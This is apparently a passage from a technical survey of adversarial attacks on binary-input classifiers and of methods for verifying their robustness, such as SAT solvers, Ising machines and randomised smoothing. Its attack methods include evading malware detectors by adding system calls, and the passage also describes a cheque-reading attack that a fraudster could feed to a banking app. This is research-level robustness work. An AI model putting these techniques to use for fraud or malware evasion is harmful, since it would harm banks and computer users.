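| Weight $w_i$ | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Possible change $d_i$ | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Change in margin $d_i w_i$ | −0.9 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.7 | +0.1 | −0.4 |

The margin starts at $0.9 - 0.2 + 0.5 - 0.45 = 0.75$. Flipping pixel 1 lowers it by 0.9, to $-0.15$, so one flip is enough.

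FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.4$ produces a grey image that is misclassified, with a margin of $-0.25$, but rounding restores the original image and its margin of 0.75. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, FGSM flips pixels 1, 3, 4 and 6, which lowers the margin to $-1.75$ but uses three more flips than necessary.

Leaving out the factor $1 - 2x_i$ also weakens the attack. The gradient of the loss is $-w$, and its largest entry is 0.7, at pixel 4. Flipping that pixel leaves a margin of 0.05. The next largest entry is at pixel 6, and flipping that as well brings the margin to $-0.35$. The attack takes two flips because it can only turn pixels white.

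The flip scores are exact here because the margin is linear. In a neural network they are estimates, and the effect of one flip on the margin can depend on which others the attacker has already made.

### All at once or one at a time

The cheapest attack computes the gradient once:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the original image.
2. Multiply each entry by $1 - 2x_i$ and sort the pixels by score.
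3. Flip the $k$ pixels with the highest positive scores and check the label.

Checking the label after each flip costs at most $k$ more runs of the classifier and avoids unnecessary flips.

The greedy attack recomputes the scores as it goes:

1. Compute the flip scores at the current image.
2. Flip the highest-scoring pixel among those it may still change.
3. Stop if the label has changed or the budget has run out. Otherwise return to step 1.

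This takes up to $k$ gradients instead of one, but allows for interactions. Consider a classifier with the margin

$$M = 2\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1) + 1.5\,x_3 - 1,$$

whose first term contributes only if pixels 1 and 2 are both white, like a crude detector for a stroke. With all three pixels white, the margin is 2.5 and the flip scores are 2, 2 and 1.5. An attacker with two flips who takes the top two scores at once flips pixels 1 and 2, but the second flip achieves nothing because the first has already broken the stroke. The margin is 0.5 and the attack fails. The greedy attack flips pixel 1, finds that pixel 2 now has a score of zero, and flips pixel 3 instead. The margin falls to $-1$.

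Greedy search can miss pixels that matter only in combination. When pixels 1 and 2 are both black, each has a gradient of zero, although flipping both would change the margin by 2, so the scores don't help an attacker who needs to complete a stroke. Greedy search also never undoes a flip, so it can use some of its allowed flips on pixels that later flips make redundant. Proving that no smaller set of flips exists requires an exact search.

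An attack can also flip the $k$ highest-scoring pixels at each step and then recompute the scores. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (Sun, 2025) does this on binary input fields, ranking each cell by its gradient times the change in its value if flipped. Its targets are networks that approximate numerical solvers for physical equations, not classifiers.

### Bits that an attacker may only add

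Malware detectors were an early test of these methods. Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, represented Windows programs by 22,761 bits, each recording whether the program contains a particular call to the operating system. Removing a call might break the malware, so the attacker may only turn a 0 into a 1. They tested four attacks, each with 50 steps:

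- **Bit coordinate ascent (BCA)** is the greedy attack, with one bit per step.
- **Bit gradient ascent (BGA)** flips every bit whose score is at least $\lVert\nabla L\rVert_2/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of bits. This threshold is the root mean square of the gradient's entries.
- **dFGSM** treats the bits as continuous values while it takes FGSM steps of 0.02, then rounds each one to 0 or 1 at a fixed threshold.
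- **rFGSM** takes the same steps but draws a random threshold between 0 and 1 for each bit, so a value of 0.7 becomes 1 with a probability of 70%.

After every rounding or flip, a logical OR with the original bits restores any call that the attack has removed. BCA and BGA return the binary vector with the highest loss among those they visited, and the two rounding methods return either the rounded vector or the original.

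On the six-pixel example, where the attacker may flip pixels in either direction, the BGA threshold is $\sqrt{1.76/6} \approx 0.54$. BGA would flip pixels 1 and 4 in its first step, which is one pixel more than necessary but two fewer than FGSM with a large step.

dFGSM takes fifty steps of 0.02, which add up to 1, so a bit can move from 0 to 1 while each step is small enough to follow changes in the gradient. The method doesn't limit the number of flips. If the gradient keeps its signs throughout, dFGSM adds every feature with a positive loss gradient, giving the same result as FGSM with a large step.

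Al-Dujaili's group trained one detector on unaltered malware and others on the output of each attack, then tested every detector against every attack. The table shows the percentage of malware that each detector missed. The last column is for an earlier greedy method that raises the network's "benign" output directly.

| Training examples | Unaltered | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | Earlier method |
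|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered malware | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| dFGSM | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| rFGSM | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| BGA | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| BCA | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |

BCA looks by far the weakest attack on the ordinary detector, but the comparison is uneven because BCA can add at most 50 calls in 50 steps, while the rounding methods and BGA can add thousands.

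BCA's published update rule can also stall. It picks the bit with the highest flip score among all bits, including those the attacker may not remove. If one of those has the highest score, the OR restores it, the vector stays the same, and the next step picks the same bit again. An implementation can avoid this by taking the maximum only over permitted flips. It is unclear from the published results whether stalling contributed to the 41.7%.

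The rows for adversarially trained detectors show why a defence needs testing against attacks it was not trained on. The detector trained on dFGSM missed only 6.4% of the malware altered by dFGSM, the same share as for unaltered malware, but it missed 99.2% of the malware altered by the earlier greedy method. Each detector did well against the attack used in its training, but only the one trained with rFGSM also did reasonably well against the others. Al-Dujaili and colleagues attribute this to more varied training examples, since random rounding produced about four times as many distinct malware vectors as ordinary training used.

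### Better rounding

Rounding at a fixed threshold works badly when the continuous attack makes small changes to many pixels. In the six-pixel example, if every pixel must stay between 0 and 1, the smallest $L_2$ change that brings the margin to zero lowers pixel 1 by 0.39 and pixel 3 by 0.22, and raises pixel 4 by 0.31 and pixel 6 by 0.18. None of these changes reaches 0.5, so rounding erases them all. Random rounding would push the margin below zero about 48% of the time, sometimes with more flips than necessary.

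*Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* introduces a simple improvement called prioritised binary rounding, which uses the continuous result as a ranking:

1. Measure how far the continuous attack moved each feature and discard changes below a small threshold.
2. Sort the remaining features from the largest change to the smallest.
3. Starting from the original binary input, set the first feature fully to the value that the attack was moving it towards.
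4. Run the detector. Stop if it is fooled, and otherwise continue with the next feature.

In the example, pixel 1 comes first and flipping it is enough.

The study tested this on Android malware with 10,000 binary features. With prioritised rounding, an attack that minimises $L_2$ fooled an undefended network on every sample, compared with 49.45% of samples with the better of the two ordinary rounding methods. Against PAD-SMA, which combines adversarial training with a second network for detecting altered inputs, the attack's success rate was 36.82% with prioritised rounding and 8.25% with ordinary rounding. Prioritised rounding helped less with an attack already designed to change few features, raising its success rate against PAD-SMA from 69.91% to 79.64%.

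The same study builds this rounding into a new attack, σ-binary. Because the number of changed features has no useful gradient, σ-binary replaces it with

$$\tilde d_H = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}.$$

For small $\sigma$, each term is 0 if a feature is unchanged and close to 1 if it has changed appreciably, so the sum approximates the Hamming distance. σ-binary minimises this sum together with the classification loss, rounds the current result at each iteration, and saves the successful binary example with the fewest changes.

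In earlier tests, PAD-SMA stayed above 83.45% accuracy against 15 gradient attacks with no limit on the number of changes. σ-binary succeeded against it on 94.56% of samples with no limit, 89.79% with at most 50 changes, and 36.34% with fewer than ten. PAD-SMA therefore seemed robust in the earlier tests mostly because the attacks were weak. It still forces an attacker to make more changes, since undefended networks failed more than 90% of the time with fewer than ten changes.

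### Measuring flips instead of estimating them

A gradient estimates the effect of every flip in one backward pass. An attacker who can see the classifier's scores can instead flip a pixel, run the classifier, and measure the effect exactly. Balkanski and colleagues took this approach in the first study of attacks on binary image recognition. Their attack, SCAR, needs no gradient, so it works on commercial software whose internals are secret.

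The basic version, Vanilla-SCAR, tries every pixel, flips the one that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct class, and repeats. So each flip on a 784-pixel digit takes 784 queries, and the chosen pixels often stand out as isolated specks.

SCAR deals with the specks by restricting most of its search to boundary pixels, those with at least one pixel of the opposite colour among their eight neighbours. Flips there look like a rough stroke edge. The restriction slightly increases the number of flips but makes the alteration much less noticeable. Unlike a background mask, it also allows the attack to alter the character itself.

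To save queries, SCAR uses two regularities. Pixels close to a useful flip are often useful too, and a pixel that was useful in one round often remains so in the next. Each round goes as follows:

1. Measure the gain, meaning the fall in confidence, for the eight neighbours of the last flipped pixel and for any pixel whose last measured gain was at least 0.1.
2. If the best of these gains is at least 0.1, flip that pixel.
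3. Otherwise measure every boundary pixel and flip the best one, whatever its gain.
4. Stop when the label changes or the budget runs out.

The shortcut probably saves little at the start of an attack on a very confident classifier. With two classes, lowering the margin from 10 to 8 reduces the usual softmax confidence by only 0.0003, far below 0.1. An attacker who can see the raw scores could use the margin instead and adjust the threshold to suit it.

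For images of digits and letters, Balkanski and colleagues limited each attack's flips to a fifth of the number of foreground pixels, so a digit with 100 foreground pixels allowed up to 20 flips. They compared SCAR with two earlier $L_0$ attacks, SimBA and Pointwise. SimBA picks pixels at random and keeps any flip that lowers confidence in the correct class. Pointwise adds random black and white specks until the label changes, then restores as many pixels as it can.

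On a network with 99.0% accuracy on binarised MNIST, SimBA succeeded on about 40% of digits before it ran out of flips, and Pointwise succeeded on about 85%. Both versions of SCAR succeeded on close to 100%. Vanilla-SCAR fooled the network on 80% of digits with at most seven flips, and SCAR needed slightly more.

A measurement on one printed word, "idle", helps explain SimBA's difficulty. Most single-pixel flips increased the text reader's confidence in the correct word, so picking pixels at random wasted most queries.

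**Printed words.** Balkanski and colleagues attacked the text reader Tesseract on 100 four-letter words that it had read correctly. They counted an attack as successful only if Tesseract returned a different English word. Flipping one pixel was enough for about half of the words. For example, SCAR turned "cape" into "tape" and "hail" into "fail". Its success rate did not approach 100% on this test, probably because many words have no other valid word within a letter or so. Pointwise had the highest success rate.

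On a cheque, the amounts in digits and in words must still match after the attack. The software reports confidence scores only for the few most likely amounts, so the two readings may at first have no wrong amount in common. Balkanski and colleagues therefore began with an untargeted attack on each reading, which lowered confidence in the true amount and caused the software to report other amounts. They then took the lower of each wrong amount's two confidence scores, chose the amount for which this score was highest, and ran a targeted attack on both readings to produce that amount.

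The attack worked on 19 of 111 cheques, or 17.1%. In one case the software read a cheque for \$401 as \$701. When the attack succeeded and the software accepted the result with high confidence, it took an average of about 12 flips and 1,615 queries for the digits and 15 flips and 8,757 queries for the words. The attack altered image files, and Balkanski and colleagues suggest that a fraudster could avoid printing a cheque by feeding such a file to a banking app in place of the phone's camera image.

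These success rates describe particular classifiers, and no attack can guarantee success within a small budget on all of them. Balkanski and colleagues prove that for images of $d$ pixels and $m$ classes, there is a linear classifier for which every class contains an image that resists any

$$\frac{d}{4} - \frac{\sqrt{2d\log m}}{2}$$

flips. For ten classes and 784 pixels, this comes to about 166 flips. The result covers only the most robust image in each class, and such an image need not look like a digit. A second result concerns typical images: there is a two-class linear classifier for which a random binary image resists at least $\sqrt{d}/8$ flips on average, which is only 3.5 flips for 784 pixels.

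For small images, a tester who has the model can measure the effect of flipping each pixel, because the 784 variants of a 784-pixel image fit in one batch on a graphics processor. Gradients save more computation on larger images. They also help when each query is slow or expensive, as it can be with a physical device. In that case, the gradients come from a simulation of the device.

### When to trust a gradient ranking

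Yan and Lau (2026), in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, work out when the gradient's ranking of pixels is reliable. Imagine changing pixel $i$ gradually from its current value to the opposite one. The gradient at the start predicts the total change in the margin correctly only if it stays constant along the way. Let $\lambda_i$ be the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. Partway through the flip, at a fraction $t$, the gradient is off by at most $\lambda_i t$, and adding up these errors from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ gives at most $\lambda_i/2$. For a binary pixel, the bound is therefore

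$$\left|\Delta M_i - (1-2x_i)\frac{\partial M}{\partial x_i}\right| \leq \frac{\lambda_i}{2}.$$

For a pixel with $C$ colour channels, the limit is $\lambda_i C/2$.

Two conditions follow, where $s_i$ is the predicted fall in the margin. Flipping pixel $i$ is certain to lower the margin if $s_i > \lambda_i/2$. Pixel $i$ is certain to be a better choice than pixel $j$ if

$$s_i - s_j > \frac{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}{2}.$$

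Suppose two pixels have predicted falls of 0.9 and 0.7, and both have $\lambda = 0.3$. Flipping either one is certain to lower the margin, but the true falls could be 0.75 and 0.85, which would reverse their ranking. In a linear classifier, $\lambda$ is zero, so the ranking is exact.

The bound is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them, because Yan and Lau do not estimate $\lambda_i$ and common networks have kinks where the gradient jumps. They instead measured how well gradient rankings matched the true effects of changing single pixels in colour photographs.

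Predicted and true gains matched poorly. On nine publicly available robust networks for CIFAR-10, their rank correlation was between 0.11 and 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match. On two networks trained against attacks on a few pixels, it was negative. The highest-ranked pixels could be especially misleading. On one robust ImageNet network, changing the top 0.1% of pixels was predicted to lower the margin by an average of 0.074, but it raised the margin by 0.020. These measurements come from images that the search had not yet broken, so they probably make gradients look worse than they would on a random sample.

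Rankings were often more reliable for choosing which altered pixels to restore than for choosing which new ones to alter. On four robust ImageNet networks, the correlation was about 0.64 for restoring a pixel and 0.06 to 0.12 for altering a new one.

### Choosing with the gradient, deciding with the loss

Yan and Lau designed an attack around these findings, called Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). It begins with $k$ random pixels set to random colours. Each step then does the following:

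1. Score the unaltered pixels by how much the gradient predicts that altering them would lower the margin, and score the altered ones by how little restoring them should cost.
2. Draw a few pixels from each group at random, favouring high scores.
3. Restore the altered pixels drawn from one group and alter the new ones from the other, using the sign of the gradient to choose their colours.
4. Run the classifier. Keep the swap only if the margin has actually fallen.
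5. After a rejected swap, do not try the same pixels again until the attack has accepted another swap or run out of candidates.

The number of pixels per swap starts at 80% of the budget and shrinks to one. GRS follows the ranking of new pixels only loosely. A pixel one standard deviation above the average is about 1.3 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. When GRS chooses pixels to restore, where the gradient is often more reliable, the ratio is about 2.7.

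The standard test of robustness to sparse attacks is an ensemble of attacks. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, combine a gradient attack with a black-box one to estimate robustness more reliably. The version that Yan and Lau used as a benchmark runs two forms of Sparse-PGD and a random search that doesn't use gradients. Sparse-PGD continues from each step whether or not the loss has improved, while the random search keeps only improvements.

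In 17 of 18 settings, GRS was stronger than the full ensemble or within one percentage point of it, and in 8 it was significantly stronger. On CIFAR-10 it ran 3.7 to 5.0 times faster than running the ensemble's members in full. Results for three of the networks show how much the choice of attack can matter. The figures are the percentage of images still classified correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

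| Network and budget | Sparse-PGD, better form | Random search | Ensemble | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 5 pixels | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10 network trained against sparse attacks, 20 pixels | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| Robust ImageNet transformer, 50 pixels | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

Testing the second network with Sparse-PGD alone would have overstated its accuracy under attack by more than 20 points. Random search would have overstated the third network's accuracy by about 14 points. GRS did less well on one robust CIFAR-10 network, where it left 6.4% of images correctly classified, compared with 4.7% for the ensemble.

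Checking the loss was the most important part of the attack. When Yan and Lau made GRS accept every swap without this check, the share of CIFAR-10 images that survived rose by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points. In a closely related version of the attack, drawing pixels uniformly instead of by gradient score raised it by only 0.5 to 1.3 points.

A simplified model shows why rejecting bad swaps helps. Suppose 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful, and the attacker may alter 20 pixels and needs to alter ten of the helpful ones to succeed. Choosing a new random set of 20 pixels for each attempt would take at least about 70 million attempts, while swapping one random pixel at a time and keeping only improvements would take about 300.

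Yan and Lau tested only colour images, but the method adapts easily to binary ones. A flip has only one possible result, so the colour rule is unnecessary, and each swap undoes one flip and makes another. Because GRS always uses its whole budget, a success with 20 flips does not mean all 20 were needed. After a success, the attacker can undo the flips one at a time, keeping each reversal that leaves the classifier fooled, as Pointwise does in its second stage.

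## Finding the smallest number of flips exactly

When an attack on a binary image fails, either the image is robust or the search was poor. A binary image has finitely many variants, so in principle a tester can settle the matter by finding the smallest number of flips that changes the classifier's answer. This minimum-flip distance is

$$d_{\min}(x) = \min\{\lVert x' - x\rVert_0 : x' \in \{0,1\}^d,\ M(x') < 0\}.$$

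An attack that succeeds with seven flips shows that the distance is at most seven. A verifier can show that it is at least five by proving that no set of four or fewer flips succeeds. The tester knows the exact distance only when the two bounds are equal.

### When sorting is enough

Flip scores are exact in a linear classifier, so a tester can find the exact distance by sorting the pixels by score and flipping them in order until the margin falls below zero. With several classes, the tester repeats this for each rival class and takes the smallest result.

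Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, prove that sorting solves the linear case and that the problem is NP-complete for neural networks with ReLU units, which output $\max(0, z)$. They show this through vertex cover, the problem of finding the fewest nodes in a graph that touch every edge. A simple classifier makes the connection visible. Give each node one black pixel and let the margin be

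$$M(x) = \sum_{\text{edges } (u,v)} \max(0,\ 1 - x_u - x_v) - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Each term is 1 while both of its pixels are black and 0 once either turns white. The margin becomes negative only when every term is 0, so the smallest set of pixels whose flips fool the classifier is a minimum vertex cover. No known algorithm solves all such problems quickly, though particular networks and images may be easy.

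### Ruling out every small set of pixels

A 784-pixel digit has 307,720 variants with one or two flips, few enough to check one by one. For larger budgets, a verifier has to rule out many variants with each calculation. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) again uses sorting to do this. Its verifier works through the network layer by layer to find a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the margin, and sorting then identifies the $k$ changes that lower this function most. If the function stays positive after those changes, no set of $k$ flips can fool the network.

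The linear function is often too loose to settle the question. FocusBranch then splits the problem into cases, such as one for each pixel that might be altered, and computes a tighter function for each. It can also use a covering design, a collection of pixel groups such that every small set of pixels lies inside at least one group. If a case can't be split further, FocusBranch passes it to a mixed-integer linear programming solver, which handles continuous and whole-number variables together and gives an exact answer if it finishes.

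Deng and colleagues first ran a gradient attack to remove images with a known adversarial example, then tried to prove the rest robust. Most attempts had a 30-minute limit. Across 13 networks for digits, clothing and small photographs, FocusBranch proved 99.8% of the remaining cases at three pixels, 98.8% at four, 86.6% at five and 56.8% at six. At five pixels it proved 641 of 740 cases, compared with 100 for the verifier from *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) and 375 for an improved version of that verifier.

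One digit network with 3,604 neurons classified 94 of 100 digits correctly. Adversarial examples within five pixels were known for 27 of those 94, and FocusBranch proved the other 67 robust, so the network's accuracy under the best possible five-pixel attack is exactly 67%. At six pixels, 32 digits had known adversarial examples and 55 were proved robust, so the accuracy is between 55% and 62%.

In these proofs, an altered pixel can take any value from black to white. A proof for a binary image therefore also covers flips, but a counterexample may contain grey pixels, which a binarised input cannot have.

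### Exact answers for binary neural networks

A binary neural network restricts its weights and the outputs of its neurons to two values, so each neuron amounts to a rule of the form "output 1 if at least $k$ of these bits are 1", with some of the bits inverted. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) introduced the first exact translation of such a network into a Boolean formula. With the flip budget added as another counting rule, a satisfiability (SAT) solver either finds an adversarial example within the budget or proves that there is none. Raising the budget one flip at a time until the solver finds an example gives the minimum-flip distance.

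A bug in the solver can make such a proof wrong, so Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, built a solver that writes out each proof for a separate program to check. In their benchmark, it produced checked proofs for 99% of the queries that had no adversarial example, compared with 62% for the best earlier approach. While developing the checker, they found and fixed a bug in their own solver. They also certified approximate counts of adversarial examples for 86% of counting queries, compared with 4% before. These counts are useful when an image has adversarial examples within the budget and the tester wants to know how common they are.

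*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) instead turns the network into binary decision diagrams, graphs that test one input bit at a time. Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the fewest flips is easy once a classifier has this form, so the hard part is building a diagram of manageable size. BDD4BNN handled networks with up to 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons. On several networks it computed the largest number of flips that can never change the answer, which is one less than the minimum-flip distance.

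### Writing robustness as a QUBO

The same question can also be written as a quadratic unconstrained binary optimisation (QUBO) problem. The goal in a QUBO is to find the 0/1 values that minimise a sum of terms, each containing at most two variables. This sum is called the energy, by analogy with the Ising model of magnetism, in which each atom's spin points up or down. Ising machines are devices or algorithms that search for low-energy states.

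Singh, Saeedi and Zhang (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, build the QUBO from three groups of variables. A flip variable $\tau_i$ is 1 if pixel $i$ flips, each neuron has a variable for its output, and helper variables hold intermediate sums. The energy is

$$H = \sum_i \tau_i + \sum_k \lambda_k P_k^2,$$

where the first sum counts flips. Each $P_k$ is zero when constraint $k$ holds, and the weight $\lambda_k$ sets the penalty for breaking it. The constraints require every neuron to compute its output correctly, the flips to stay within the budget, and the final label to change.

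Take one neuron with three white pixels as inputs and all weights positive, which outputs $y = 1$ if at least two pixels are white. After any flips, the pixel values are $z_i = 1 - \tau_i$. Written in binary, their sum has two digits, and the first is the neuron's output. The constraint is therefore $z_1 + z_2 + z_3 = 2y + a$, where the helper $a$ is the second digit. The attacker wants $y = 0$, so the energy is

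$$H = \tau_1 + \tau_2 + \tau_3 + \lambda(z_1 + z_2 + z_3 - 2y - a)^2 + \lambda y^2.$$

| State | Flips | Broken constraint | Energy, $\lambda = 1$ | Energy, $\lambda = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image unaltered, $y = 1$, $a = 1$ | 0 | Output must change | 1 | 3 |
| One flip, $y = 0$, $a = 1$ | 1 | Neuron must compute correctly | 2 | 4 |
| Two flips, $y = 0$, $a = 1$ | 2 | None | 2 | 2 |

The minimum-flip distance is two. With $\lambda = 3$, the two-flip solution has the lowest energy, and that energy equals the distance. With $\lambda = 1$, the unaltered image has the lowest energy, because breaking one constraint adds less energy than making two flips.

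Singh and colleagues set every weight to 1 and report that their lowest-energy solutions satisfied all constraints, but the example shows that this weight doesn't guarantee that result. A weight above the flip budget would guarantee it, because a single broken constraint would then add more to the energy than all the permitted flips combined. However, a larger weight also widens the range of coefficients, which is a problem for hardware that stores them in only a few bits.

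To read a solution, the tester applies the flip variables to the original image, runs the real network on the result and counts the flips. If the label has changed, the modified image is a counterexample even if the solver left some other constraint broken, and its flip count is an upper bound on the distance. A lower bound requires proof that no state has lower energy, which Ising-style searches do not provide.

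### What the Ising studies found

Singh and colleagues trained small ten-class networks on binarised MNIST, each with one hidden layer of seven neurons. Their version of the neuron constraint needs $2^n - 1$ inputs, so they padded each 28 by 28 image with zeros to 1,023 bits. The attacker could flip only selected pixels that are usually blank.

The table compares three solvers. Gurobi is commercial optimisation software that can prove a solution optimal, but it was stopped early to save time. The other two are simulated annealing and the free energy machine, which adjusts a probability for each variable as a temperature falls and then rounds the probabilities. The last three columns show how many constraints each solver's solution broke.

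| Image size | Network accuracy | Flippable pixels | Flip budget | Variables | Constraints | Gurobi | Simulated annealing | Free energy machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 43% | 16 | 8 | 276 | 533 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 × 7 | 41% | 32 | 32 | 413 | 2,643 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 × 11 | 62% | 64 | 32 | 676 | 8,020 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 28 × 28 | 66% | 256 | 128 | 2,235 | 1,027,318 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

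At full size, only the free energy machine satisfied every constraint. Singh and colleagues ran its altered images through the original networks and confirmed that the labels changed within the budget. In one 28 by 28 example, the label changed from 2 to 6. They show the flipped pixels in pictures and call the alteration in that example sparse, but they do not tabulate flip counts, so it is hard to judge how close the solver came to the minimum.

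They also tried special-purpose hardware on a smaller problem, a two-class network with 28 by 28 images and up to 15 flips. Fujitsu's Digital Annealer, a conventional chip designed for QUBOs, satisfied all 1,273 constraints in 0.37 seconds. Gurobi took 61 seconds, and simulated annealing took 3.6 seconds. The best sample from D-Wave's quantum annealer satisfied only 356 constraints.

Vadlamani, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, dropped the requirement that a solution satisfy every constraint. They simulated a chip that stores the QUBO coefficients in memory and does the arithmetic there. Lowering the memory's supply voltage causes random errors in the stored coefficients, which help the search escape poor solutions. Raising the voltage again lets the search settle. They drew 2,000 samples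 for each of six problems, covering the digits 0 and 1 at three image sizes, and counted a sample as a success if the altered image changed the network's label.

At 28 by 28, the simulated chip produced 438 successful attacks for one digit and 1,510 for the other, while simulated annealing produced 1,110 and 484. Simulated annealing did better on four of the six problems. Low energy was a poor guide to success. For the first digit, all 2,000 of the chip's samples were within 5% of the reference minimum energy, compared with 1,304 for simulated annealing, but simulated annealing found more than twice as many successful attacks. This would be expected if many low-energy states break the constraint that the label must change.

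The target networks were also inaccurate. The 7 by 7 network was 16% accurate on a two-class task, far worse than guessing, and the reported accuracy at 28 by 28 was 56%. At full size, the attack could flip up to 256 pixels, enough to erase a 100-pixel digit and draw another of the same size. The check that Vadlamani and colleagues describe compares only labels, so an attack can count as a success even if people would no longer read the image correctly. The claimed 178-fold speed-up over an ordinary processor is a projection from an earlier chip.

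Both studies therefore find counterexamples but do not prove any image robust, despite the word "verification" in their titles. Neither compares its solvers with a greedy attack such as SCAR on the same networks, which would be the obvious test of whether the QUBO is worth using.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, combine Ising search with proof for small changes to grey values rather than flips. They argue that a single large QUBO needs too many variables and is too sensitive to the penalty weights. Instead, the Ising solver generates a candidate pattern of which neurons are on or off, and a classical linear program checks whether any permitted input produces that pattern and how low the margin can go. Each impossible pattern yields a new constraint that rules out many others. Their bound on the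 number of rounds assumes either an exact solver for the search or a classical filter that rejects repeated candidates.

### Guarantees from random flips

Randomised smoothing gives a lower bound on the smallest number of flips using only the classifier's outputs. It flips each pixel with probability $\beta$, classifies the noisy copy, repeats this many times and returns the most common class. The bound applies to this vote, not to the original classifier.

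Suppose $\beta = 0.2$. Flipping one pixel of the input makes any particular noisy copy at most $0.8/0.2 = 4$ times as likely as before. If fewer than 12.5% of noisy copies get a wrong label, one adversarial flip cannot bring that share to 50%, so the vote stays correct. By the same argument, the vote is guaranteed to stay correct after two flips if the share is below 3.1%, and after three if it is below 0.8%. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) calculates the best limit that holds for every possible classifier. The paper estimates the share from 100,000 noisy copies, so each guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

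On binarised MNIST, they certified 92.1% of digits against one flip, 77.4% against two, 52.4% against four and 9.7% against seven. They also checked every possible change of one or two flips, and found that 95.4% of digits were robust to one flip and 92.6% to two. At two flips, about 15% of digits were therefore robust but not certified. On ImageNet, they certified 53.8% of photographs against one changed colour value and 17.6% against seven.

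Equal flip probabilities work poorly for mostly blank images. With $\beta = 0.2$, a digit with 100 white pixels out of 784 loses about 20 of them and gains about 137 in the background. *Discrete Randomized Smoothing Meets Quantum Computing* (2024) describes a scheme by Bojchevski and colleagues that sets separate flip probabilities for zeros and ones, so that noise can remove strokes without adding too many white pixels to the background.

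Smoothing is also the only one of these methods that works directly on a physical classifier, since the others need exact weights. Ng and colleagues' optical system processes 100 images a second, so running 100,000 noisy copies of one image would take about 17 minutes. The smoothing calculation allows for random detector noise that is independent between runs, but not for a device that drifts during the test.

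## Changing only the background so that people can still read the image

An altered binary image should stay legible, but a limit on the number of flipped pixels is not enough to ensure this. Ten flipped pixels that would look like dust near the edge of a page can make a small digit unreadable if they fall in the middle of it.

Attacks on grey and colour images usually avoid this problem by keeping each change too small to see. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026), for example, attacks text-reading software with changes limited in size, which are meant to leave the image looking identical to a human reader. Balkanski and colleagues point out that changes to binary images cannot be made this small.

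Some attacks on greyscale images also allow visible changes. *AIRRI* (2026), which aims to make documents readable for people but not for software, lets pixels change by up to a quarter of the brightness range. With its strongest attack, three text-recognition programs got between 49% and 58% of characters wrong on the attacked lines of one data set.

A common way to keep a binary image legible is to leave the object or character alone and change only the background.

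### Masked attacks

A background mask $B$ has one entry per pixel: $B_i = 1$ if the attacker may change pixel $i$, and $B_i = 0$ if not. For grey images, the attacker multiplies each PGD step by the mask:

$$x_{j+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x_j + \alpha\, B \odot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_j, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. If PGD begins from a random point, the random change needs masking as well. Applying the mask only once, after the last step, gives a weaker attack. PGD will have chosen background changes that work together with changes to the object, and the mask then removes the changes to the object.

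For binary images, the attacker ranks only the permitted flips and makes the one with the highest flip score:

$$i^* = \arg\max_{i:\,B_i=1}\ (1-2x_i)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}.$$

Multiplying the scores by the mask is not quite the same, because every protected pixel then gets a score of 0 and ranks above any permitted pixel with a negative score.

In the earlier six-pixel example, flipping one white pixel was enough to bring the margin of 0.75 below zero. If only the three black pixels, 4 to 6, may change, flipping them changes the margin by $-0.7$, $+0.1$ and $-0.4$ respectively. The attack then needs two flips, at pixels 4 and 6. If the mask also protected pixel 6, no attack would succeed.

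A mask cannot reduce the number of flips needed, because every masked attack is also an ordinary attack. If only one flip is allowed, this classifier would pass the masked test but fail the unmasked one.

### Choosing which pixels to protect

An attack can be restricted to pixels outside the character's exact outline, or to adding pixels only. In a clean binary image of a white character on black, the two rules are equivalent because every background pixel is 0 and can only be turned on. They differ on a scan with stray specks or ruled lines, where the outline rule lets the attacker delete those marks and the add-only rule does not. The add-only rule suits an attacker with a pen or a projector, who can add ink or light but cannot easily remove it.

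An outline mask lets the attacker fill the holes and openings of a character. A **bounding box** around the character protects those too and is easier to compute. MNIST digits fit inside a 20 by 20 box, so the attacker can still change at least 384 of the 784 pixels.

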